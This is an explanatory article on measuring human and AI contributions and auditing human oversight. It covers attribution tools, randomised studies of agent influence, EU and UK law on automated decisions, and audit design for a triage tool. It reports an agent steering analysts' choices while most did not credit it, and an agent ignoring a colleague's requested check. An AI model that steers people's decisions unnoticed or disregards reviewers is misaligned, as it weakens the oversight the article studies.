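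Models contributed more to the details than to the direction. In ordinary chats, they created 33% of the requirements in writing tasks, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. In a separate set of logs from more autonomous agents, the shares were 5%, 18% and 6%. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals. However, CoTrace counts only requirements that somebody put into words, and its instructions exclude methods of implementation. An agent that picks a statistical method without saying so can change the analysis without affecting the agent's score. In simulations, assistants that had to send a message before each use of a tool contributed 42.9% of the requirements, compared with 24.5% for those that didn't have to. The assistants that had to send messages may have taken more initiative, or they may just have stated more of their choices.

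In manual checks, the pipeline's labels were over 90% accurate, so a human reader would usually label a conversation the same way. But the checks can't establish what the user would have asked for without the AI's draft.

### How users and graders responded to the analysis

Ten people planned a trip with an AI, rated each party's contribution from 1 to 5, then explored CoTrace's analysis of their conversation and rated it again. On average, they lowered their own rating for carrying out the task by 1.8 points and raised the AI's by 0.5. Ratings of who had shaped the goals moved in both directions, so the AI's mean rating fell by only 0.4 points even though individual ratings of it changed by an average of 1.6.

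Nine of the ten participants said the tool had made them aware of something new. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The study had no comparison group that rated the conversation twice without the tool. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have moved their ratings towards the numbers on the screen, and that results from frequent AI users planning a trip may not apply to other people or less familiar tasks.

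Two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, used CoTrace to review two students' logs from the same assignment. In three of the four reviews, they changed their estimate of how much the student had relied on the AI. But one gave a student a grade of 0, while the other left the same student's grade at 100. A contribution score doesn't determine how much help is acceptable. Kim and colleagues describe the scores as estimates, not measures of responsibility or quality. CoTrace also can't detect AI use from a finished essay without the log.

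### Influence when neither option is wrong

Experimenters can test whether an AI changed a decision by randomly varying its advice. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic report by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes such an experiment with 50 analysts trained to infer causes from data. The analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices the analysts faced, such as whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to weight the results by farm or by production.

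For each choice in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The participants didn't know about the coin flips. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Nobody can measure over-reliance here, because neither option is wrong. But the coin flips make it possible to measure influence:

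influence = share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when it favours B

On the four analytical choices, participants took the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if it had no influence. Subtracting the 14% of the time they took the other side gives an influence of 72 percentage points. Because the agent's side was random, prior agreement with the agent can't explain the result.

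The participants' own explanations gave little sign of this. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may still have been aware of its influence, since people asked to justify a choice usually give reasons and may not think to say who suggested them. But an auditor with only the written explanations would have missed most of the agent's role.

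An auditor who examined only the last decision would also have missed much of the agent's influence. The agent's position on whether to expand the programme shifted recommendations by 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the sides it had taken on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

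Cornelißen reports that when the agent had no assigned side, as in normal use, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Several analysts who used it could therefore reach the same conclusion, and a reader might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

The effect may be larger or smaller in other settings, because the agent had instructions to favour one side, the study used only one task, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not farming. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Logs from this kind of experiment would still be a useful test for CoTrace, which should attribute a large share of the influence on these choices to the agent.

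### A warning that did not reach the answer

Other projects have a right answer, and one member of the team may have the knowledge to find it. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) studied whether that knowledge reaches the final result. They ran 1,482 sessions on 38 archaeology problems, in which an AI agent worked alone or with one or two simulated human colleagues. One colleague was instructed to focus on data analysis, and the other on whether the evidence answered the question.

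Default teams shared data, messages and an editor but had no rules about who should check what. In the main alternative, the team first agreed on a written plan of who knew what, who was responsible for what and what evidence the answer needed. It also decided which actions required approval, and from whom. The researchers tested each part separately as well, although in the version with approvals alone they assigned the approvers themselves. For teams with both colleagues, the average results were:

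| | Quality of answer (0–1) | Support from evidence (0–1) | Messages | Evenness of initiative (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent alone | 0.71 | 0.28 | – | – |
| Default team | 0.63 | 0.19 | 6.1 | 0.54 |
| Shared plan only | 0.69 | 0.23 | 15 | 0.81 |
| Preassigned approvals only | 0.64 | 0.22 | 6.5 | 0.58 |
| Shared plan and approvals | 0.76 | 0.23 | 18 | 0.85 |

With two extra colleagues, the default team did worse than the agent alone. Adding both the plan and approvals more than made up for this, but the team's lead over the agent alone (0.76 against 0.71) is no larger than the standard errors of about 0.05. The agent's answers when it worked alone were also better supported by the evidence than those of any team.

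One pair of traces shows where a default team went wrong when asked in which century copper first peaked. The copper measure rises from −0.50 in 3600 BCE to 0.69 in 3500 BCE, and the correct answer is the 35th century BCE. In the default team, the data-analysis colleague asked for broader evidence and for an answer that matched the question, but nothing required the agent to act on these requests. The agent smoothed the data, searched for peaks in the result and entered the 9th century BCE, about 2,600 years too late. In the team with a plan and approvals, the same colleague checked the definition of a peak before the agent compared the candidates. The agent then revised its calculation before editing the answer.

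A designer can tell from the final score only that the default team was wrong. The trace also shows that someone on the team had already asked for the right check, so a rule requiring the agent to respond would have been more useful than another expert. But Kotalwar and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so it does not show how often warnings are ignored.

The experiment used Collaborative Gym, an earlier benchmark by Shao and colleagues (2024) that scores both the process and the result of work in a shared workspace. The last column of the table comes from one of its process measures:

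evenness = −Σ p log p ÷ log n

Here p is each participant's share of the moments when someone takes the initiative, and n is the number of participants. If two people each take the initiative five times, the score is 1. If one does so nine times and the other once, it is 0.47. The score measures how evenly participants shared the initiative, but not how well they used it. With only the evidence-focused colleague, the shared plan raised evenness from 0.37 to 0.69, while answer quality fell from 0.68 to 0.64.

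No real people took part in the sessions, and simulated patients were poor predictors of how real people used medical chatbots. Kotalwar and colleagues therefore present the simulations as a source of ideas to test with people.

### Testing the measures on an analyst with known habits

Researchers can also use a simulated person for the more modest purpose of checking whether a measure detects behaviour they set in advance. Li and Nakahara (2026), in *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, did this for a form of data analysis in which an AI agent proposes a chart, an analyst accepts, rejects or changes it, and the agent remembers those judgements in later sessions.

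Their test used data from 1,567 production runs at a semiconductor factory. The analyst had to find the sensor readings that best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. Each chart displayed six to ten sensors chosen from 272, so there were far too many possible charts for anyone to try them all. Li and Nakahara propose five measures:

| Measure | What it asks | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
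| Complementarity | Does the pair beat each member alone? | The pair's error is lower than both the analyst's and the agent's |
| Intervention efficiency | How much human effort does a good chart take? | Rejections and changes needed to reach a target, and the improvement from each |
| Appropriate reliance | Does the analyst accept the right proposals? | Acceptance rates for good and bad proposals, plus the variety of charts tried |
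| Knowledge retention | Does the agent need less correction over time? | Interventions needed in later sessions, with and without the agent's memory |
| Agency, trust and load | Will experts want to keep using it? | Questionnaires |

The first four come from logs. Li and Nakahara did not test the fifth, because a simulated analyst has no feelings to report.

To test the reliance measure, the researchers set the analyst's tendency to accept proposals at values from 0 to 1. An analyst who knows nothing about the sensors and accepts 70% of proposals should accept about 70% of the bad ones and reject about 30% of the good ones. As the tendency rose from 0 to 1, measured over-reliance (accepting bad proposals) rose from 0 to 1, and under-reliance (rejecting good ones) fell from 1 to 0. The two were equal at a setting of 0.49, close to the expected 0.5. The measure therefore matched the behaviour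 the researchers had set.

In the retention test, the number of interventions needed to reach the target fell from 2.18 to 0.70 over five sessions when the agent remembered earlier judgements. Without the memory, it rose from 1.95 to 2.47. Each session used a different part of the data, but this comparison makes it unlikely that the number fell because the later sessions were easier.

These results validate the calculations but are not evidence about people, because Li and Nakahara chose the simulated analyst's habits instead of fitting them to human data. They point out that real analysts learn, anchor on suggestions and get stuck on familiar ideas. Even in the simulation, the reliance measure worked best for an analyst with no expertise. Once the analyst knew some of the important sensors, under-reliance barely changed with the tendency to accept proposals. Auditors would need to test the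 measure on experienced engineers before using it to audit them.

The complementarity results also depend on the simulation's design. The pair beat both of its members in 35% of settings overall. It did so in 93% of the settings where the analyst knew none of the important sensors, but in none where the analyst knew at least half. When the researchers gave more weight to a chart's readability and scaling, the overall figure rose to 67%, although nobody's behaviour had become more collaborative.

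Like RAIR and RSR, the first four measures require an answer key as well as logs. A real factory may not have that key until long after the analysis, if ever. Complementarity also requires sessions in which the analyst and the agent each work alone.

### Turns, backtracking and disagreement

Measures such as the number of turns or reversals need no answer key, but they are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues explain why in *Alignment-Process-Outcome*, which describes a collaboration as a path across a disc, from the problem at the centre to a finished solution on the rim. Distance from the centre represents progress, and direction represents the kind of solution. Backtracking towards the centre loses progress, but it may let the team set off in a better direction. A team that agrees on everything may go straight to a mediocre solution.

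Distance and direction are independent in this picture, and they infer from this that process and outcome are independent too. But teams that backtrack more could still do better or worse on average, and only data can show whether they do.

In simulated teams with two colleagues, the plan and approvals tripled the number of messages and improved the answers. With only the evidence-focused colleague, the shared plan raised the number of messages from 3.5 to 9.5 but did not improve the answers. In Kim's simulations, the number of requirements a session produced had almost no correlation with the quality of the work (r = −0.002). A longer or more detailed exchange is therefore weak evidence of quality in either direction.

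Reversals are just as ambiguous. The successful copper team revised its calculation after checking its method, while the default team went ahead with a wrong answer. In Anthropic's experiment, a coin flip decided which side the agent argued for, and participants who had already taken the opposite side gave it up in 60% of cases. Software that counted reversals would treat both changes alike. An auditor needs to know what prompted each reversal and whether anyone checked the new position.

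Disagreement is hard to count. Li and colleagues note that "I support Plan A" and "I oppose Plan A" are similar in wording and topic, so software that compares texts by similarity could mistake opposition for agreement. A person who does not disagree may also have never formed a view. Cornelißen reports that in 39% of the decisions in Anthropic's experiment, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. An auditor should count such decisions separately from those in which the person compared both options and then agreed with the agent.

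## Legal tests of whether a human really took part

It also matters legally whether a person considered the alternatives before agreeing with an AI. Suppose an employer uses software to score a job applicant and then rejects her. Unless somebody properly considered her application, the decision may count as automated even though an employee clicked "reject". If it does, she has additional rights.

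Results would be a poor basis for this test. The employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, just as call workers in Allegheny County never learned what a visit to an uninvestigated family would have found. The rules also protect the chance to have a person hear one's case and to challenge the decision, which an accurate score can't provide.

### When a score counts as the decision

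Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

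Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. EU guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) warn organisations that they cannot avoid it by "fabricating human involvement", such as by having an employee confirm whatever the software recommends. The guidelines expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

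The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data. It told her the score but not the details of how it was calculated, which it kept secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was too low.

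The judges wanted to ensure that someone who could explain the score had to do so. If they had treated the bank as the only decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score, and the bank could not have done so because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells scores for job applicants, if employers reject nearly everyone who scores badly.

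Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the classification of the score depended on a factual finding. That finding was the share of low scores that ended in refusal, which is a simple interaction measure. The court did not say how high the share must be. A high share, like a low override rate, may only mean that the scores are accurate.

Auditors could get better evidence by comparing applicants just above and just below a bank's cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 60, and the bank refuses 95% of people who score 59 but 20% of those who score 61. The two groups should be nearly identical in other respects, so the cut-off probably explains most of the difference. If loan officers were giving real weight to other evidence, refusals would change more gradually with the score.

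The Dutch data protection regulator fined Uber about EUR 825 million after finding that it had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer reviews between 2018 and 2022, according to the EDPB's October 2026 notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. The regulator found the decisions fully automated, so it did not have to judge the quality of any human review.

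### What the AI Act requires by design and in use

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

| | Who must act | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12: logs | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates |
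| Article 14: human oversight | Mainly the provider | The people overseeing the system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system |
| Article 26: use | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

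Employers do not have to meet these requirements yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The GDPR already applies to both categories.

Articles 12 and 14 mostly concern what a system's design must make possible. An employer could buy a system with full logs, clear warnings about automation bias and a working override button, and its recruiters could still accept every score. Article 26 is closer to actual use because it requires the deployer to choose suitable people and monitor the system. But a recruiter can be competent, trained and authorised and still not read the application. None of the three articles sets a rate at which reviewers must catch wrong outputs or requires a test of whether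 they catch them.

The logs may not describe the review either. Article 12 specifies their minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. An auditor could therefore see who confirmed a match, but not necessarily what they compared or whether the second person already knew the first one's answer.

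A system can comply with the AI Act and still make decisions that are solely automated under the GDPR. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who takes part in the system's operation, from a human "on the loop", who supervises it and intervenes when necessary. A supervisor who watches a recruitment system's overall results and can stop it may provide the oversight required by Article 14 of the AI Act. But if nobody considers the individual applicants, their rejections can still count as solely automated.

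### Oversight that improves decisions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a more demanding form of oversight. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions", as opposed to a formality. It defines effective oversight as having a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. The EDPS states that the paper does not offer a legal interpretation, so these definitions do not change the test in Article 22.

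The difference matters for Team B, whose overrides did as much harm as good. The person clearly took part in the decisions but did not improve on the AI, so the oversight would not be meaningful or effective in the EDPS's sense.

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the output, the freedom to override it and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS's examples show that being able to override an output is not enough. In Poland, advisers at public employment offices could change the category an algorithm gave to a job seeker, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices, but their performance targets rewarded them for issuing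 more notices.

Even reviewers who are free to disagree may not correct unfair advice. The EDPS describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals make hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A regulator could find that they had real control over their decisions, even though their involvement would have done little to protect a candidate whom the AI treated unfairly.

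The EDPS also proposes, as a precaution, that deployers presume a system is operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations, and that they apply effective oversight. The organisation would then have to find out what its reviewers are doing before describing the software as mere decision support.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed its rules on automated decisions. The changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). The new Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

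In the EU, Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that UK organisations may automate significant decisions in a wide range of circumstances if they provide safeguards. Tighter restrictions apply to sensitive information, such as health data. Organisations must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. An employer that wrongly describes its process as human may therefore be withholding these safeguards from applicants.

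The ICO has not finalised its guidance on AI and automated decisions, which *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), published on 13 November, still listed as forthcoming. The regulator is also preparing a statutory code. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO asked for evidence on AI agents, including how organisations log what the agents do.

The ICO has applied the test to recruitment. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the regulator engaged with more than 30 employers, most of which believed their tools only supported human decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes from the evidence that, in practice, they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The regulator mainly considers whether a person can really influence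 the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

In one of the ICO's case studies, software labels candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager can read every candidate's answers and has been trained to review every score. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. In another example, a recruiter considers every candidate's score, profile and answers, can also consult their CVs, and then decides. The ICO regards this as meaningful involvement.

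The first manager had access to the answers, suitable training and a button to click, so an auditor who checked only for those would have passed the process. In the case study, two candidates for the same job can also have different legal positions, because a candidate rated green may get a proper review while one rated red does not. The ICO expects meaningful human involvement for every candidate if an employer wants to stay outside the rules on automated decisions. Helping to design the scoring system does not count, because it happens before anyone applies.

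High agreement with the AI should not be enough to show that a human did not really take part. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes earlier ICO advice that decisions may count as solely automated where reviewers routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition protects reviewers who agree because the scores are good.

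Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for further legislation in September 2026, recommending an AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that the committee considers the "mere presence" of a human insufficient. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and enough time to act on that view. These are recommendations, and the test in force is still the one in Article 22A.

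The committee's standard would be hard to verify by asking reviewers, because most of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment rated a recommendation as mainly their own even though the agent had helped shape it. A reviewer's initial judgement would be better evidence of independence, despite its side effects.

### What a rejected applicant's record should contain

Suppose the applicant from the beginning of this section receives a red label and a score of 38 out of 100, and a hiring manager rejects her. She asks whether anyone really considered her application. None of these laws sets out a complete list of what the employer must have recorded, but the tests suggest four questions:

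| Question | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| What did the manager see? | The score and label as displayed, and which answers, CV and other documents the manager opened | Having access to a CV does not show that anyone read it |
| When did they see it? | When the score appeared, when the manager opened the application and decided, and when the rejection took effect | A review after the rejection could not have influenced it |
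| What could they change? | The manager's role, training and authority, the available options, and any targets or extra approvals that discouraged a different decision | An override button is of little use if a superior forbids overrides |
| Why did they agree? | A reason specific to this applicant, including evidence for or against the score | "Low score" only repeats the software's output |

Two possible records show the difference. In the first, the manager opens a list of 60 red candidates at 16:02 and rejects them all at 16:03, giving the reason "did not meet threshold". In the second, the manager opens her application at 10:14, reads her answers and CV, and rejects her at 10:20. The manager notes that the software was wrong to mark her down for communication, but that the job requires a driving licence she doesn't have.

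She is rejected in both cases, and both would count as agreement with the AI in an override rate. But the second manager disagreed with part of the software's assessment and had an independent reason for rejecting her. The note also gives her something to challenge. If she does have a licence, she can prove it, whereas she can't do much with "did not meet threshold".

Even the second record is not conclusive. The manager may have opened the CV without reading it, or asked a chatbot to write a plausible note. One record also can't show whether the manager would have noticed a wrong score. The employer could check that with a planted-error test, adding fictitious applications with strong answers and an incorrect red label, then counting how often managers overrule the label. This would test the whole process, but the employer would still need the individual record to answer her question.

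An employer that wants to rely on such records has to plan for them. The GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply with its principles, so the claim that managers can always overrule the system is weak without evidence. But it also requires organisations to keep no more personal data than necessary, and for no longer than necessary, so a list of the documents a manager opened is easier to justify than a video of the manager's screen.

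### The cost of compulsory approval

One objection to fixed approval steps is that they slow people down without making anyone safer. The evidence of habitual approval among programmers gives this some support. Crick cites Green's (2022) review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argues that these policies often require people to do things they cannot do reliably, and may give false reassurance about flawed algorithms. The EDPS quotes a warning from Crootof and colleagues (2023) that hybrid systems can combine the worst of humans and algorithms, as when "human slowness roadblocks algorithmic speed".

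An employer that spends five minutes on each of 600 red candidates needs 50 hours for the reviews. If the managers stop reading after the first hundred, the other 500 candidates wait longer for a decision that the software has effectively already made. McClune (2026) adds in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that existing systems penalise the person who overrides them. The EDPS likewise notes that reviewers may fear the consequences of overruling a recommendation that later proves correct.

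These are strong arguments against treating a required click on every case as protection, but much weaker ones for letting managers use their discretion without a record. Without a record, neither the applicant nor an auditor can distinguish a manager who considered an application and agreed with the score from one who never opened it. Under the UK rules, an employer that cannot review every applicant properly can instead acknowledge that the rejections are automated and provide the safeguards.

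That option could concentrate human effort where people ask for it. If 30 of the 600 candidates contested their rejections, the employer could spend half an hour on each in only 15 hours total. But candidates who don't know that software rejected them, or don't expect a challenge to succeed, would get no human review. The employer would have to tell all 600 clearly that software had rejected them, and check a random sample of those who didn't contest it. In the EU, it would first need to qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22.

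An employer that keeps human review can reduce the burden by having the software record what managers open and when. Requiring written reasons only when managers override a score makes agreement the easier choice, so the employer could instead require them for a random sample of all decisions. An auditor could then estimate how often managers considered the evidence, but an applicant outside the sample would have no written reason for her rejection.

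## A proposed set of records and measures for auditors

A record of one rejected application can show what a manager opened and when. To find out whether managers usually catch wrong scores, an auditor has to combine many such records into measures. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes measures for testing whether a human-AI team is ready for use. Lee considers a team ready if its users can recognise when the AI is likely to be wrong, adjust how far they rely on it and recover from errors under real working conditions.

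### Lee's four families of measures

Lee sorts the measures by four questions:

- Outcome measures: what happened? They compare the team's accuracy with that of the person and the AI alone.
- Reliance and interaction measures: how did people use the AI? They include acceptances, overrides, changes of answer and the time each took.
- Safety and harm measures: what went wrong? Examples are harmful changes of mind, near-misses and cases that staff should have referred to a superior but didn't.
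- Learning and readiness measures: what changed over time? They show whether good habits last and carry over to a new task or software version.

Most of the formulas need only the first answer, the advice, the final answer and the right answer. For Teams A and B, the main ones give:

| Measure | Formula | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team gain over the person | Final accuracy − person's accuracy alone | 10 points | 10 points |
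| Team gain over the AI | Final accuracy − AI's accuracy alone | 0 | 0 |
| Regret | Share of cases where the person or the AI was right at first − final accuracy | 12 points | 12 points |
| Accept-on-wrong | Final answers that match wrong advice ÷ cases with wrong advice | 20/20 (100%) | 12/20 (60%) |
| Changed-to-wrong | Right first answers that became wrong ÷ all cases | 12/100 (12%) | 4/100 (4%) |
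| Reliance slope | Share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted | 100% − 100% = 0 | 90% − 60% = 30 points |

To calculate the calibration gap, auditors also need the person's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap is the average distance between that confidence and the result, scored as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Auditors should adjust some of these formulas before using them. A person who never looked at the advice would still agree with 58 of the 80 correct recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. That gives a reliance slope of 32.5 points, higher than Team B's, because being right on one's own also raises the slope. If auditors calculate the slope only from the 34 initial disagreements, the person who ignores the AI scores 0 and Team B scores 30.

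The calibration gap rewards overconfidence. A nurse who is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is well calibrated, but her gap is 0.32. If she always reported 100% confidence, it would fall to 0.20. Squaring each distance between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) before averaging fixes this, because she would then score 0.16 for reporting 80% and 0.20 for reporting 100%.

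Even the ideal user in the earlier example with sharp and blurred scans would incur 6 of the 12 points of regret. Lee therefore treats zero regret as a reference point, not a target. Lee's AI-harm measure has the same formula as changed-to-wrong, so the two are not separate pieces of evidence. The formula also leaves out the AI's advice, so it would count a case as AI-harm even when a doctor abandons a right answer that the AI had supported.

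An audit in Kenya shows why auditors need to count acceptance of bad advice separately. Clinicians at 16 clinics wrote a note and could then press a button for advice from a language model, so the system kept versions of the note from before and after the advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. They found harmful advice in 115, and in 67 of those (58%) at least part of it reached the final note. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients. The overall acceptance rate alone would have suggested cautious use, because clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice in 62% of the reviewed consultations.

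### The workflow around the decision

Lee's measures mostly describe individual decisions. Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, propose a record of the whole workflow. Their paper came out of a workshop for researchers, companies and regulators. The record begins with the process the AI replaced and what the organisation hoped to improve. It then sets out:

- which tasks the AI agent has, and whether it may recommend, decide or act
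- where people review its work, override it or refer a case to someone else
- what staff do about unusual cases and system failures, and how they recover from them
- significant errors, and actions by the agent that nobody approved
- total human effort, including checking and repair
- effects on workers' skills, learning, careers and job satisfaction.

The effort entry can show that a tool said to save time takes more time than it saves. For example, a tool might save nurses 20 seconds on each of 6,000 patients, or about 33 hours in total. If the nurses then spend an extra minute on each of 900 disagreements with the tool (15 hours) and 10 minutes reassessing each of 150 patients misclassified partly because of it (25 hours), the hospital loses about 7 hours overall.

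The authority entry determines how much human review the workflow needs. Wu, Ziems and colleagues would delegate more to an agent when people can easily inspect its output, correct its errors before they do serious harm, and tolerate the consequences of a mistake. A nurse can correct a triage level in seconds, but an hour in the waiting room may already have harmed a patient with a heart attack.

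### Setting up the audit of a triage tool

Triage nurses decide how urgently each patient in an emergency department needs care. Most American departments use a scale that runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 and is explained in the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) describes a tool that recommends one of these levels. The tool predicts the patient's risk of critical care, emergency surgery and admission from their age, sex, vital signs, complaint, medical problems and how they arrived. The nurse sees the recommended level with an explanation and may choose a different level.

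After three departments introduced the tool, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. These figures don't show whether the additional low-urgency patients could safely wait. The audit below, which uses invented numbers, is designed to check this in a department with a similar tool.

For each patient, the software would log:

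| Stage | Fields |
|---|---|
| Patient | Coded identity, arrival time, age, complaint and vital signs, and which of these the tool received |
| First judgement | The nurse's own level and confidence, in the group that answers first |
| Advice | Recommended level, predicted risks, explanation, software version and time of display |
| Checking | Repeated vital signs, earlier records opened, calls to a senior nurse |
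| Decision | Final level and time, with a short reason for a random sample of all decisions |
| Later events | Changes of level while waiting, time to see a doctor, critical care, surgery, admission or death |
| Effort | Minutes spent on triage, checking and reassessment |

The auditor randomly assigns 60 nurses to three equal groups for 12 weeks. The first group sees the advice immediately, as in normal use. The second enters a level before seeing the advice. The third works without advice, while the software stores what it would have recommended. The third group's records show how accurate the nurses and the tool are separately on the same patients. Comparing the first two groups shows how much answering first changes behaviour.

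Randomising nurses instead of patients means that no nurse has to keep switching between interfaces. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later trial in the Kenyan clinics, randomised clinicians for a similar reason. When nurses are randomised, the analysis has to allow for similarities between patients of the same nurse.

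### Choosing cases for expert review

If each group sees 6,000 patients, experts cannot review them all. Reviewing only the overrides would take less work, but it would miss errors that the nurse and the tool shared. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends also reviewing a random sample of cases in which clinicians agree with an AI that grades clinical text.

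Suppose nurses who see the advice before choosing a level follow it for 5,100 patients and override it for 900. Experts review 300 of each and find 30 wrong levels among the agreements and 60 among the overrides. Each reviewed agreement represents 17 patients and each reviewed override represents 3, so the estimated error rate is (30 × 17 + 60 × 3) ÷ 6,000, or 11.5%. Combining the samples without these weights would wrongly give 90/600, or 15%. About 510 of the estimated 690 errors are in cases where the nurse and the tool agreed. For nurses who choose a level before seeing the advice, the auditor would sample separately from cases where that first level matched the advice and cases where it didn't.

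The random sample may contain few of the patients at greatest risk, so experts should also review everyone who soon needed critical care or emergency surgery. The auditor should report those results separately.

Three experts rate each case independently, using only what the nurse could have known at triage. They don't see the tool's level or the nurse's level. They also don't see what happened later, because a good result can follow an unsafe decision. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed hospital records to AI systems day by day. Of the runs that reached an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included a decision with moderate or severe potential for harm.

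The triage audit can borrow Chen and colleagues' rules for settling disagreements. They took the median of three ratings and sent cases with widely differing ratings to a senior physician, who also checked a random 10% of the rest. Experts may still disagree a lot. In the pilot, ten raters judged whether the same 50 decisions carried moderate or severe potential harm, and their agreement was only 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A triage auditor should run a similar pilot and clarify the rating criteria before the main review.

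With 600 cases per group, three experts would make 5,400 ratings, which would take 270 hours at three minutes per rating. An AI could rate every case, but it may apply a different standard. Chen and colleagues' AI judge rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the physicians.

### Setting the thresholds

AHRQ's *Chapter 8. Evaluation and Quality Improvement*, guidance from a US health agency, says that departments often aim to assign 90% of triage levels correctly. A department that prefers to err towards urgency might accept 80%, provided that no more than a fifth of its errors (4% of all patients) understate a patient's urgency.

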